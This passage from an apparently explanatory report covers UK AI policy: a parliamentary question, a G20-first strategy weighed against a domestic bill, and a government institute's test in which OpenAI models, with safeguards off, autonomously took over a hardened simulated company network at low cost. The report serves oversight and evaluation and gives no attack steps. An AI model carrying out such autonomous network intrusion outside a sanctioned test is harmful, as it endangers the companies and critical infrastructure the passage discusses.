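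On 19 November, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-enabled cyber-attacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 27 November that the government would share its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami.

There is a sensible case for this order. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the dispute in September showed how little Britain can do when the US government objects to sharing a model. If the United States agreed to common rules on testing, AISI's access would be more secure than any British law could make it. Companies would also find it easier to follow one set of rules than different rules in each country.

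But the plan depends on countries that may not want it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thought Britain could lead through the G20 but would need the support of both the United States and China. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block an agreement. Even a strong agreement would not bind companies until countries wrote it into their own laws, so Britain would probably still need a bill.

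Waiting is also risky. If the trend AISI measured in February continued, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete would grow nearly sevenfold between Burnham's appearance and the end of 2027. Ministers could reduce the risk by drafting a bill while they negotiate. The business committee made its recommendations for Britain first, without waiting for the G20 to settle the domestic questions, and opened a call for evidence on a global convention the same day.

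### AISI's result of 1 December

The day after Burnham's appearance, AISI published its results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

This test was much harder than the one Claude Mythos Preview had first passed in April. AISI had strengthened Zero Energy's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. The models had to do original security research to succeed. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which many criminals could afford.

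AISI stated three limits to the result. The models' safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody was actively defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and respond. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into a similar network from outside, but it is strong evidence of what they could do once they had that access.

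The perfect record is also stronger evidence if more runs were completed. Five successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, and 20 in 20 with a rate as low as 86 per cent. Either rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt, since an attacker who failed could usually afford to try again.

The business committee had agreed its report three weeks before this result appeared, so members could not have used it. The result would have given them a measured example of the kind of ability they wanted the government to set limits on. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. OpenAI had chosen that rating scale itself. It had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and no British law required it to get approval first.
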